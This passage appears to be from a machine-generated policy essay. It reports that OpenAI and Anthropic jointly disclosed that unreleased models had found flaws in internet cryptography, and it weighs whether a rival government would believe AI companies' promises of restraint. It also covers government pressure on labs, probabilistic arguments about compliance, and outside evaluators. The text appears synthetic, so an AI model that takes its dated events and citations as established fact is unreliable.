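Such news also travels fast. The Phoenix article on Kaplan's post appeared at 7:15 the next morning in Beijing.

### The cryptography announcement

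On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic revealed an ability that no outsider could have found by watching their data centres. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

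The companies named no algorithms and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Secrecy makes sense, because a full account would help criminals before banks and governments could change their systems. But it also prevents B from confirming what the companies found or judging how much further their models could go.

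The announcement is some evidence of good intentions, because a country that wanted to keep reading B's messages would lose something by warning everyone to change their cryptography. Telling B about exact flaws in its power grid would be stronger evidence, because B could check and repair them. The companies also told the American government first, so B would have to wonder whether American agencies had used the weaknesses before the announcement, and whether they could now read encrypted messages they had recorded years ago, which new standards cannot protect.

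B might not trust the recommended replacement either. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had weakened a random-number generator that the American standards institute, NIST, had approved. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

Competition may also have encouraged the companies to speak up. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes their reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs". If they expected a foreign laboratory to find the same weaknesses soon, they gave up less by announcing them, and even a company trying to deceive might have announced them. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years early. This makes the warning more believable, since they are paying to act on it, but it is little evidence of what the American government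 will do with the discovery.

### Would a foreign government believe a company?

Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to those of the American state. Patell and Guest quote this finding in connection with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. DeepMind was based in London but belonged to Google's parent company.

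This finding is about capability, and about researchers who weren't making policy. It doesn't show that Beijing would also see a company's restraint as American restraint, and Beijing might have good reason not to. A's government can buy or demand the best model that any of its companies has, so it makes sense for B to count that model among A's weapons. But if one company refuses to build something dangerous, A's government can ask another.

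The American government can choose among several AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose B thinks that each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to an agreed limit, independently of the others. The chance that all four keep to it is then only 41 per cent. If B also sees a 20 per cent chance that the government will order a company to break the limit, that chance falls to 33 per cent. Such an order is plausible, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets a president require companies to put defence contracts first.

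In practice the four decisions would not be independent. Once one company broke the limit, the others would fear losing customers and staff, and their investors would ask why they were waiting. OpenAI's history suggests how strong this pressure can be. When its board, including Toner, dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. A foreign government would have reason to doubt that a cautious board could hold a company to a promise that its staff and investors disliked.

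Companies can also weaken their own signals of restraint. OpenAI's post on human control describes AI as strengthening national security. Amodei's second essay on slowing the frontier supports three bills on chips and chipmaking tools, and Mowshowitz summarises its argument as saying that America has enough of an advantage over China that it can take reasonable precautions. Such statements may reassure American voters, but an official in Beijing could conclude that the companies want to slow down only as long as China stays behind.

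CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that a signal can be much stronger when companies and governments send it together. The cryptography announcement was a joint signal. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and the government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. The joint signal gave the warning more authority, but it also gave B better evidence that the companies and the state act together, which makes the companies' abilities look more threatening.

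The American government could use the same cooperation to support restraint. The leading developers have already agreed with the White House to establish safety standards. If Congress turned a common limit into law, an American company could no longer gain by being the first to break it. Washington could then explain the limit to Beijing through the new channel for AI incidents, though Beijing would still need some way to check that American companies were complying.

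Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could tell OpenAI a good deal about whether Anthropic was keeping its word. The Chinese government would have less reason to believe them unless it had helped choose them, and the American government may not want such evaluators inside a company that has just found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography.
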